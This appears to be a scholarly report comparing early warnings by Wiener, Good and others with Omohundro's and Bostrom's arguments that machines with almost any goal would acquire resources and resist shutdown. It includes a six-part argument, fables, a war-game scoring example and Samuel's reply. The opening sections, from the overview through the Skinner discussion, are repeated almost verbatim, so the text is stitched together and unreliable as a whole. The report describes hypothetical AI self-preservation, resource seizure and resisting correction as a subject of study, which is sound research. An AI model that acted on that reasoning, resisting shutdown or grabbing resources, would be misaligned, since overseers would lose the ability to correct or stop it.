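# Early warnings that machines with fixed goals would seize resources or resist control: Wiener, Good and the Riemann hypothesis example

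## What the later arguments claim about machines and their goals

Before 2000, a few scientists warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared such machines to the magical objects in folk tales that grant wishes literally. I. J. Good, a British statistician, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Later writers credit Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of artificial intelligence, with a related thought experiment, though the evidence for this is second-hand. In it, a machine consumes the Earth to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

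These warnings resemble an argument that took its present form between 2007 and 2012, mainly in the work of the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argued that a capable machine with almost any goal, even a harmless one, would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown. Worry about machines is easy to find in writing from before 2000, but it is much harder to find an author who starts from a machine with a harmless goal, concludes that it would take resources or resist shutdown, and explains why.

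Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call most thinking on the subject before the millennium extremely speculative. They say this changed in the 2000s, when researchers began to treat machines as rational agents that maximise expected value. The later argument relies on this view of machines, and a one-sentence summary leaves out some of its steps.

### Final and instrumental goals

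David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man replies that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thought that nobody could have one. Avoiding pain is here a final goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake. Exercise and health are instrumental goals, or subgoals, which the man pursues only because they help him reach another goal.

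Hume then gave a second chain of reasons. The man may want health because he needs it for his work, work because it brings money, and money because it is the "instrument of pleasure". This chain ends in pleasure and the earlier one in freedom from pain, but both include health. A man who cared about neither, and wanted only to finish building a cathedral, would also need his health. The modern argument about machines depends on this overlap, which Hume did not pursue.

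### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses that are still known by the names he gave them. The orthogonality thesis begins: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, in the Philippines, and one that calculates decimals of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a machine could be very intelligent without being wise. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated set of goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

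This claim about which machines are possible leaves open which ones engineers will build, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not mean any particular goal would be easy to install. He also points out that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, so the claim could hold even if anyone who fully grasped those facts would have to act on them.

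The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. Agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, because those subgoals would improve the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom gives no formula, but one can write his condition down. A subgoal *s* is convergent if

P(*G* is achieved | the agent attains *s*) > P(*G* is achieved | the agent does not attain *s*)

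for a wide range of final goals *G* and of situations. The agent need not value *s* for itself. Just before the formal statement Bostrom puts the thesis more strongly and writes of "almost any final goal". The difference matters, since a wide range of goals can still leave out a great many, possibly including the ones that engineers would choose.

He names five convergent subgoals, each with its reason:

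- Self-preservation. If the goal lies in the future, an agent that still exists then can usually do more for it.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. An agent with altered goals will stop working for the old ones.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection. Better technology gets more of the desired result out of the same inputs.
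- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything that its goal calls for.

Bostrom discusses exceptions to all five at length. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. Intelligence uses resources, and an agent that can consult reliable experts may not need more of it. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an efficient way to gather resources or faces equally powerful rivals.

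Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued for much the same tendencies from the economic theory of rational choice. The dispute continues. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the search space that its programmers defined. Bostrom accepted Omohundro's underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He remarks that people do not normally have a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals. Similarly, saying that a machine "wants" or "pursues" something describes what it does and need not imply any feeling.

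### The six parts of the argument

Between the harmless goal and the dangerous machine lie six claims.

1. The machine pursues the goal as given, whether or not its makers had that goal in mind.
2. Intelligence does not correct the goal. A cleverer machine gets better at reaching it and does not exchange it for a more sensible one.
3. The machine grows more capable, to the point where people can no longer count on outthinking it.
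4. The machine takes resources (matter, energy, computing power, money or access) as a means to the goal.
5. The machine resists interference as a means to the goal. It acts to prevent people from stopping, correcting or replacing it.
6. Parts 4 and 5 hold for almost any goal.

Even if a truly intelligent machine would know what its makers meant, as people often reply to part 1, it could still pursue the goal they gave it. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, considers a machine with the goal of making people smile, which might work directly on their facial muscles. The machine may understand that its makers had happiness in mind, but its goal is still to make people smile. This answer depends on part 2, which needs slightly more than the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonality shows only that a clever machine with a silly goal can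 exist. Showing that a machine would keep its silly goal as it grew cleverer also requires the argument for goal-content integrity, which is that a change of goal is nearly always a loss when judged by the present goal.

The argument holds whether Part 3 happens because the machine improves itself, as we would expect from cognitive enhancement, or because people keep building better machines for their own reasons.

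Part 5 requires the machine to do something about the switch, or about the people near it, because a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. If a machine finishes its work before anybody can reach the switch, the result may be disastrous, but the machine has not resisted anything; people were too slow.

Part 6 makes the argument general. After reading a story about one machine with one goal that acquires resources and resists interference, a reader can still think that the designers chose an unlucky goal. A person can also accept some parts of the argument without accepting the others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, agrees that goals are extraneous to intelligence, which is close to part 2. But he sees no reason why clever robots would want to depose their masters, and attributes this expectation to a "parochial alpha-male psychology" that people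 project onto machines.

### Literal obedience without any search for power

A misspecified goal is one that differs from what the machine's makers wanted. This worry belongs to part 1 and convergence belongs to part 6. The example of a chess robot is enough to distinguish the two.

Suppose the makers of a chess robot want it to win games, and they write its goal as "make the number in the win counter as large as possible". The robot can then add to the counter without playing, a failure that Omohundro described in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It can fail its makers in this way without acquiring money, stealing computers or stopping anyone from unplugging it. The damage is slight in chess, but a hospital computer ordered to shorten the waiting list could do serious harm by deleting names.

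Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would be dangerous even if its makers got the wording right and it aimed to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to obtain both, by theft if that would work. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could not win games while unplugged.

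The robot's goal is also misspecified in a broad sense, since its makers surely did not want it to rob banks, and Omohundro's own remedy includes adding terms for human interests to the robot's goals. But the makers described the chess correctly. Their omission matters only because money and an intact power supply help with chess, and describing the chess more carefully would not change that. Both would help about as much with checkers or with proving theorems.

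In *Superintelligence* Bostrom gives the two failures separate names. Perverse instantiation means fulfilling a request literally, in a way that those who made it did not foresee and would hate. Infrastructure profusion means diverting most available resources into equipment for the goal, harming humanity in the process. *Superintelligence 12* traces perverse instantiation back to genies and King Midas, and it files the Riemann hypothesis example under infrastructure profusion, together with Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips. Burden et al. first use the paperclip machine to illustrate perverse instantiation and later use it for instrumental convergence. Either choice is defensible, because a machine that converts the planet into paperclips both follows its orders literally and takes resources. Any story of a wish gone wrong can therefore count as an ancestor of the paperclip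 machine, even the story of Midas, in which nothing tries to gather power.

### Old texts and new labels

Modern labels add to the confusion. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a useful timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, running from 1863 to 1993. Under 1947 he lists "perverse instantiation", a phrase he credits to Bostrom, for a Jack Williamson story in which machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere with every part of human life. Under 1977 he lists "convergent instrumental goals" for Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, whose program spreads from computer to computer, protects itself and gathers resources. The plot shows that Ryan could imagine a machine doing what parts 4 and 5 describe, but not that he thought nearly any goal would lead a machine to do so.

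Historians of political thought have argued about this sort of reading for decades. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, warned that what researchers expect to find can turn the history of ideas into mythology. Åsard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, sets out the mistakes Skinner had in mind. A historian may treat scattered remarks as a doctrine, blame an author for failing to supply one, make a system out of an author's inconsistent writings, or infer influence from a chance resemblance. In what Skinner called the mythology of prolepsis, the historian attends to what a work later came to signify and overlooks what its author was trying to do. Skinner even denied that classic texts can answer modern questions at all, which would rule out the present question too. I think a comparison of arguments can survive his criticism only if it sticks to reasons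 that the older authors actually gave.

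## What the later arguments claim about machines and their goals

Before 2000, a handful of scientists warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared such machines to the magical objects in folk tales that grant wishes literally. I. J. Good, a British statistician, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Later writers, on second-hand evidence, credit Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with a thought experiment in which a machine consumes the Earth to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

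These warnings resemble an argument that took its present form between 2007 and 2012, mainly in the work of the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argued that a capable machine with almost any goal, even a harmless one, would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown. Worry about machines is easy to find in writing from before 2000, but it is much harder to find an author who explains why a machine with a harmless goal would take resources or resist shutdown.

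Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call most thinking on the subject before the millennium extremely speculative. They say this changed in the 2000s, when researchers began to treat machines as rational agents that maximise expected value. The later argument relies on this view of machines and has several separate steps.

### Final and instrumental goals

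David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he can't answer, and Hume thought nobody could. Avoiding pain is a final goal here, something an agent pursues for its own sake. Exercise and health are instrumental goals, or subgoals, which the man pursues only because they help him reach another goal.

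Hume then gave a second series of reasons. The man may want health because he needs it for his work, work because it brings money, and money because it is the "instrument of pleasure". This series ends in pleasure and the earlier one in freedom from pain, but both include health. A man who cared about neither, and wanted only to finish building a cathedral, would need his health too. Hume drew no conclusion from this overlap, but the modern argument about machines rests on it.

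### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument into two theses whose names are still used. The orthogonality thesis begins: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His examples include a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates decimals of pi for ever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a machine could be very intelligent without being wise. He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

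This claim is about which machines are possible, not which ones engineers will build, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. He also points out that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. The claim could therefore hold even if, as some moral philosophers believe, anyone who fully grasped those facts would have to act on them.

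The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. Agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, because those subgoals would improve the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom gives no formula, but one can write his condition down. A subgoal *s* is convergent if

P(*G* is achieved | the agent attains *s*) > P(*G* is achieved | the agent does not attain *s*)

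for a wide range of final goals *G* and of situations. The agent need not value *s* for itself. Just before the formal statement Bostrom puts the thesis more strongly and writes of "almost any final goal". The difference matters, since a wide range of goals can still leave out a great many, possibly including the ones that engineers would choose.

He names five convergent subgoals, each with its reason:

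- Self-preservation. If the goal lies in the future, an agent that still exists then can usually do more for it.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. An agent with altered goals will stop working for the old ones.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection. Better technology gets more of the desired result out of the same inputs.
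- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything that its goal calls for.

All five of these goals have exceptions, which Bostrom discusses at length. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. Intelligence uses resources, and some animals give part of it up when they no longer need it. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable experts may also do without more intelligence. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't gather resources easily or that faces equally powerful rivals.

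Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued for much the same tendencies from the economic theory of rational choice. The dispute continues. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the search space that its programmers defined. Bostrom shared Omohundro's underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that people do not normally have a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals. Likewise, saying that a machine "wants" or "pursues" something describes what it does and need not imply any feeling.

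### The six parts of the argument

Between the harmless goal and the dangerous machine lie six claims.

1. The machine pursues the goal as given, whether or not its makers had that goal in mind.
2. Intelligence does not correct the goal. A cleverer machine gets better at reaching it and does not exchange it for a more sensible one.
3. The machine grows more capable, to the point where people can no longer count on outthinking it.
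4. The machine takes resources (matter, energy, computing power, money or access) as a means to the goal.
5. The machine resists interference as a means to the goal. It acts to prevent people from stopping, correcting or replacing it.
6. Parts 4 and 5 hold for almost any goal.

A truly intelligent machine would perhaps know what its makers meant, as people often reply to part 1, but it might still have a different goal. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, discusses a machine with the goal of making people smile, which might work directly on their facial muscles. The machine may understand that its makers had happiness in mind, but its goal is still to make people smile. This answer depends on part 2, which needs slightly more than the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonality shows only that a clever machine with a silly goal can exist.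 To show that a machine would keep its silly goal as it grew cleverer, one also needs the goal-content integrity argument that a change of goal is nearly always a loss by the standard of the present goal.

The argument works whether part 3 comes about because the machine improves itself, as one would expect from cognitive enhancement, or because people keep building better machines for their own reasons.

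Part 5 requires the machine to do something about the switch or the people near it because a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. This is easy to confuse with mere speed. If a machine finishes its work before anybody can reach the switch, the result may be a disaster, but the machine has not resisted anything.

Part 6 makes the argument general. If a story describes one machine that acquires resources and resists interference in pursuit of one goal, a reader could still think that the designers chose an unlucky goal. A person can also accept some of the parts without accepting the others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, agrees that goals are extraneous to intelligence, which is close to part 2. But he sees no reason why clever robots would therefore want to depose their masters, and attributes that expectation to a "parochial alpha-male psychology"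 that people project onto machines.

### Literal obedience without any search for power

A machine has a misspecified goal when the goal it was given differs from what its makers wanted. This worry belongs to part 1 and convergence to part 6, and the example of a chess robot is enough to show that the two are different.

If the makers want the robot to win games but write its goal as "make the number in the win counter as large as possible", the robot can add to the counter without ever playing. Omohundro described this failure in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can fail its makers in this way without money or stolen computers, and without stopping anyone from unplugging it. The damage is slight in chess, but a hospital computer ordered to shorten the waiting list could do serious harm by deleting names.

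Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would be dangerous even if its makers got the wording right and it did aim to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to obtain both, by theft if that would work. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games.

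In a broad sense, the chess robot's goal is misspecified too, since its makers surely did not want it to rob banks. Omohundro's own remedy includes building such systems with cooperative goals. But the makers described the chess correctly. Their omission matters only because money and an intact power supply help with chess, and these would help about as much with checkers or with proving theorems, so describing the chess more carefully would not solve the problem.

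In *Superintelligence* Bostrom gives the two failures separate names. Perverse instantiation means fulfilling a request literally but in a destructive way that its makers never foresaw. Infrastructure profusion means diverting most resources into equipment for the goal, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12* traces perverse instantiation back to genies and King Midas, and it classes the Riemann hypothesis example as infrastructure profusion, together with Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips. Burden et al. use the same paperclip machine to illustrate perverse instantiation first and instrumental convergence later. Either choice is defensible, because a machine that converts the planet into paperclips both follows its orders literally and takes resources. But this overlap lets anyone looking for precursors of the paperclip machine find one in every story where a wish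 goes wrong, even if nothing in the story tries to gather power. Midas, for example, only goes hungry because his food turns to gold.

### Old texts and new labels

Modern labels add to the confusion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, from 1863 to 1993. Under 1947 it lists "perverse instantiation", for a story by Jack Williamson in which machines ordered to guard people from harm end up meddling in everything people do. Muehlhauser credits the phrase to Bostrom. Under 1977 the timeline lists "convergent instrumental goals", for Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a program spreads from computer to computer, protects itself and gathers resources. The plot shows that Ryan could imagine a machine doing what parts 4 and 5 describe, but not that he thought nearly any goal would lead to this behavior.

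Historians of political thought have argued about this sort of reading for decades. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, warned that researchers' expectations can turn the history of ideas into mythology. Åsard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, sets out the mistakes Skinner meant. A historian may take scattered remarks for a doctrine, blame an author for failing to supply the doctrine, smooth an author's inconsistent writings into a system, or infer influence from a chance resemblance. In what Skinner called the mythology of prolepsis, the historian focuses on a work's later significance and loses sight of what its author was trying to do. Skinner even denied that classic texts can answer modern questions, which, taken at full strength, would rule out asking who anticipated Bostrom. A comparison of arguments is probably still defensible if it sticks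 to reasons the older authors actually gave.

This report therefore counts a part as present in an old text only if the author gives the reason for it. A story about a machine that fights its operators contains part 5 only if the author explains that the machine fights because a shutdown would keep it from its goal. Pride, hatred or a longing for freedom would be different explanations, and they do not generalise to a machine that only plays chess.

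Hume is a good test case. His example, in which health serves two different ends, resembles instrumental convergence, but he never claims that the overlap extends to other ends or explains why it should, so part 6 is absent. He comes much closer to part 2. He argued that reason cannot account for our ultimate ends, because every reason for wanting one thing points to some further thing, and the series has to stop somewhere. This is the kind of reason part 2 requires, though Hume gave it for human beings, not machines.

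## Wiener: a machine given the wrong purpose and too fast to stop

Wiener, who taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeatedly warned from 1949 until his death in 1964 that people may give a machine a purpose that differs from what they want, and that the machine may act on it so fast that they find out too late. This can happen even if the machine has no will of its own and does nothing to stop people from switching it off.

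Wiener also wrote a few lines about defiant machines, clever slaves and a genie that plans to kill the man who frees it. These lines sound more like the modern argument than his main warning does, but it takes close reading to see what reasons, if any, he gave for them.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War Wiener worked on the mathematics of prediction to improve anti-aircraft fire. In 1943 he, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published an account of purpose that did not require conscious intention. A torpedo that follows a ship measures how far off target it is, steers to reduce the error, and measures again. Engineers call this return of information "feedback". Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, explains that in cybernetics the torpedo's pursuit did not differ essentially from a person's intentional movement.

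In simplified form, the machine acts to reduce the distance |*g* − *x*| between its target *g* and its present position *x*. Someone outside the feedback loop chooses *g*. The loop cannot correct a badly chosen target, because it measures every error against that target.

Wiener (1950) presented cybernetics to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he cautioned that words such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" are grossly inadequate for precise scientific thinking.

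The torpedo's method is as fixed as its target. Wiener's later warnings concern machines that learn, and his usual example is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book of 1964, describes how such a program works. For each legal move it calculates a figure of merit, for instance

merit = *a* × (command of the board) + *b* × (mobility) + *c* × (number of pieces)

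and it plays the move with the highest figure. After a series of games it goes back over the record and adjusts *a*, *b* and *c*, so that positions typical of won games score higher and positions typical of lost games score lower. Weights of 9, 4 and 4 might become 10, 3 and 2. The program changes how it plays, but winning remains the test of every change.

After a day or so of this, Samuel's program could beat him fairly consistently. By his own account he was no expert at checkers, and with more practice he beat it again. The episode still impressed Wiener because Samuel could not foresee the play of a program he had written himself. Wiener (1960) had already concluded in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. That is a strong description of the checkers program. Samuel could no longer predict its moves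 or count on beating it, but he could have switched off the computer whenever he liked.

### How the warning developed

The earliest version of Wiener's warning is in an essay on the coming machine age that the *New York Times* requested in 1949. He wrote two drafts, but the newspaper printed neither. A researcher found the second in the MIT archives in 2012, and Markoff, a *Times* reporter, published excerpts the next year. Much of the essay is about factory workers, whose labor Wiener expected to lose its market value. Towards the end he adds that the machines will do what people ask of them, which may not be what people should have asked.

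*The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared the following year, and Wiener revised it in 1954. In the revised edition he discusses Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would collect information on production and public opinion, work out how people would probably respond, and let the state outplay everybody else. Wiener expected the harm to come from people who used such a machine to control other people. He did not expect it to seize control by itself, because he thought it far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purposive behavior.

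Wiener added that a person who hands a decision to a machine without first examining the principles by which it decides is still responsible for the result.

By December 1959, when Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, Samuel's program had beaten its author and Wiener's tone had changed. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. *Science* printed an adapted version of the lecture in May 1960, in which he combined the mistaken purpose with the problem of speed for the first time. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the press treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines taking over from mankind.

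*God and Golem* argues that a mistaken wish is most dangerous when people can't correct it along the way. People usually get what they want by stages, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. In Wiener's terms, the feedback goes through them. If engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to turn back. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells, unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

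### What the three fables model

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a sorcerer tells his apprentice to fill the water barrel and goes out. The lazy boy remembers part of a spell and uses it to make a broom fetch the water. The broom does this promptly and well, but when the barrel overflows, the boy finds he has forgotten the words to stop it. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home and recites them.

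The story models a machine with no off-command, or at least none that the operator knows. It also shows how an instruction to a machine can leave out part of the purpose behind it. The sorcerer wanted a full water butt, and a servant who understood that would stop once it was full. The boy set the broom to fetching water, which has no natural end. Wiener pairs the story with a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In modern terms, the factory has an open-ended goal, because more resources always advance the goal a little further and no amount of output gives a reason to stop.

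"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, is about a wish that comes true in a way the wisher never thought to rule out. A sergeant-major brings back from India a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His host wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the host's son works then arrives to report that the son has died in the machinery and that the company offers £200 in sympathy. The parents wish their son back, and something knocks at the door in the dark. They use the third wish to send the ghost away.

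As Wiener reads "The Monkey's Paw", the paw will produce £200 whether the son lives or dies, because the father did not mention his son in the wish. The magic is indifferent, which fits the comparison with a machine. Jacobs's story also allows a reading in which the magic is meant to do harm, since the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to prove that defying fate is foolish. Wiener mentions this detail but does not use it in his argument.

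The genie comes from the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman breaks the Seal of Solomon on an old jar and lets out a genie. The genie had at first intended to reward its rescuer, but over the ages it decided to kill him instead. The fisherman plays on its vanity by getting it to show how so great a being could fit into so small a jar. Once it is inside, he puts the lid back on.

In 1960 Wiener listed the story of the fisherman and the genie among tales in which magic grants exactly what is asked for. It doesn't belong there, because the fisherman makes no wish and the genie grants none. Wiener had used the story better in 1954, when he compared two types of decision-making machine to the monkey's paw and the genie. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw and follows its instructions to the letter. A machine that learns is like the genie, and nothing obliges it to make the decisions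 its owners would have made, or ones they could accept.

Ten years later he wrote that learning machines would be literal-minded too. He did not explain the change, but Samuel's program fits both descriptions. It is perfectly literal about what counts as a win, and its author could not foresee how it would go about winning. (Marvin Minsky later used some of the same fables.)

### The war game and the clever slave

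Wiener thought that governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Programmers would have to train such a machine on a war game, with rules that define victory, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. Humanity would probably be extinct before the machine had enough examples, and weapons change too quickly for old experience to stay relevant. If the game's rules leave out something the country cares about, Wiener argued, the machine is likely to find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country values, perhaps including its survival.

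An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the game gives ten points for each enemy missile site destroyed, takes away five for each of the country's own sites lost, and does not count cities. One plan destroys 20 enemy sites, loses 10 of the country's own and leaves every city standing, for a score of 150. Another destroys 30 enemy sites but loses 20 of the country's own and 40 cities, for a score of 200. The machine chooses the second plan. A more capable machine would choose it more reliably, since greater skill only makes it better at finding the higher score.

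The obvious remedy is to put survival into the rules. In *God and Golem*, Wiener agreed that programmers would have to do so explicitly, but he doubted that they would. War games had always been behind the times, and nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the damage could only be guessed at. He thought that those who guessed lowest could appear patriotic, while generals, admirals and missile companies had an interest in believing that such a war still made sense. He wrote that many of them would repeat the mistake in "The Monkey's Paw" of wishing for £200 without asking that the son be kept safe.

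In the 1960 paper, Wiener follows the war game with a discussion of slavery, which he calls self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want slaves who are intelligent enough to help them and also perfectly obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argues that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed him. Wiener concludes that as machines work at a higher psychological level, they come closer to the dominance that Butler foresaw.

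The comparison with the Greek slave is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The broom and the war machine bring disaster because they carry out their orders completely, whereas the slave is a threat because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener does not explain how a machine would come to have any. On a milder reading, the Roman comes to depend on advice he cannot judge, and the slave runs the household without ever disobeying an order. This would fit Wiener's complaint that people accept decisions from machines without asking about the principles behind them, and the slave would not need to resist anyone.

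### Why a working switch may not be enough

The speed argument is the most original part of the 1960 paper. Wiener spreads it over several pages, but it reduces to five steps.

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people. They can do this without being more intelligent.
2. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, sooner or later. Understanding takes time, however, and may arrive long after the machine has finished.
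3. Automatic programming makes the delay worse, because the designer and the operator no longer know many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.
4. People control things by feedback. They need information that something is going wrong before they have any reason to intervene.
5. People may therefore not know when to turn the machine off until it is too late, even if the switch works perfectly.

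Wiener illustrates the fourth step with a disease. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot sense the position of his limbs, so he cannot stand up. Ataxia can disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine has a working switch but no timely information about when to use it.

Some figures, invented for illustration, make the size of the problem clearer. Let a machine take 1,000 actions per second, and let its operator need four minutes to notice that something is wrong and six minutes to decide what to do and reach the switch. Then

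actions before the machine stops = 1,000 × (240 + 360) = 600,000.

If the damage becomes permanent after 50,000 actions, the operator is too late after 50 seconds, more than three minutes before noticing anything. Even if the operator decided instantly, the machine would take 240,000 actions before the operator noticed a problem. People would have a full ten minutes to react only if the machine ran at about 83 actions per second or fewer.

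Wiener says in *God and Golem* that a digital computer can do in a day what would take a team of human computers a year. A team that tried to check the machine's arithmetic by hand would fall about a year further behind every day.

The ratio between the two speeds matters more than either speed itself. A bottle factory is slow compared with a computer, but its owner still goes bankrupt because he gets his sales information six months late. Wiener writes that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. He also applies this to scientists, who work within a historical process far slower than a human life and can see only a small part of where it is going.

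A mistaken purpose and great speed are dangerous together. People can correct a slow machine's purpose as they go, and speed is welcome when the purpose is right. In his most quoted sentence, Wiener therefore warns that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

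In *God and Golem*, Wiener discusses fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, and judges them nearly worthless against a danger that nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself when it breaks down because he already knows that the danger is an explosion. The same objection applies to making a machine stop after every thousand actions and wait for approval, since the person who approves each batch has to know what a bad one looks like.

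Wiener proposed keeping people involved at every stage. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence and leave the choice to an expert. A medical machine could pick out relevant signs and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. This method gives up some of the speed people wanted from the machine. It also depends on having an expert, and Wiener pointed out that there are no experts on nuclear war.

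### Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program had supplied some of Wiener's best evidence, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. It can do none of this until people instruct it how to proceed. Anyone who disagreed, he thought, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

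Pessimists Archive quotes the central sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in it, which shows that he was responding to Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over man's world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

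The point about will does not affect Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory could ruin its owner and the war machine could sacrifice the cities without having a will. Wiener had made the same point himself in a paper from the early 1950s, where he wrote that the machine's dangers come from human stupidity in material form, not from "an independent will". Samuel quoted this passage in 1981, when he commented on the paper for P. R. Masani, the mathematician editing Wiener's collected works. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's conclusion still valid.

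The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in can mean two things. It may mean that the program and its data determine every move, which is true, malfunctions aside, but just as true of a machine that destroys its own side while strictly following the rules of a war game. It may also mean that the programmer foresees every move, but Samuel's losses to his own checkers program refute that. Wiener gave this answer in *God and Golem*, remarking that a programmer who had foreseen all of the program's new habits should have had no difficulty in beating it.

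Samuel's complaint about magic seems fair when applied to the clever slave and the genie. Both have purposes that no owner gave them, and Wiener did not explain how a machine could acquire such purposes.

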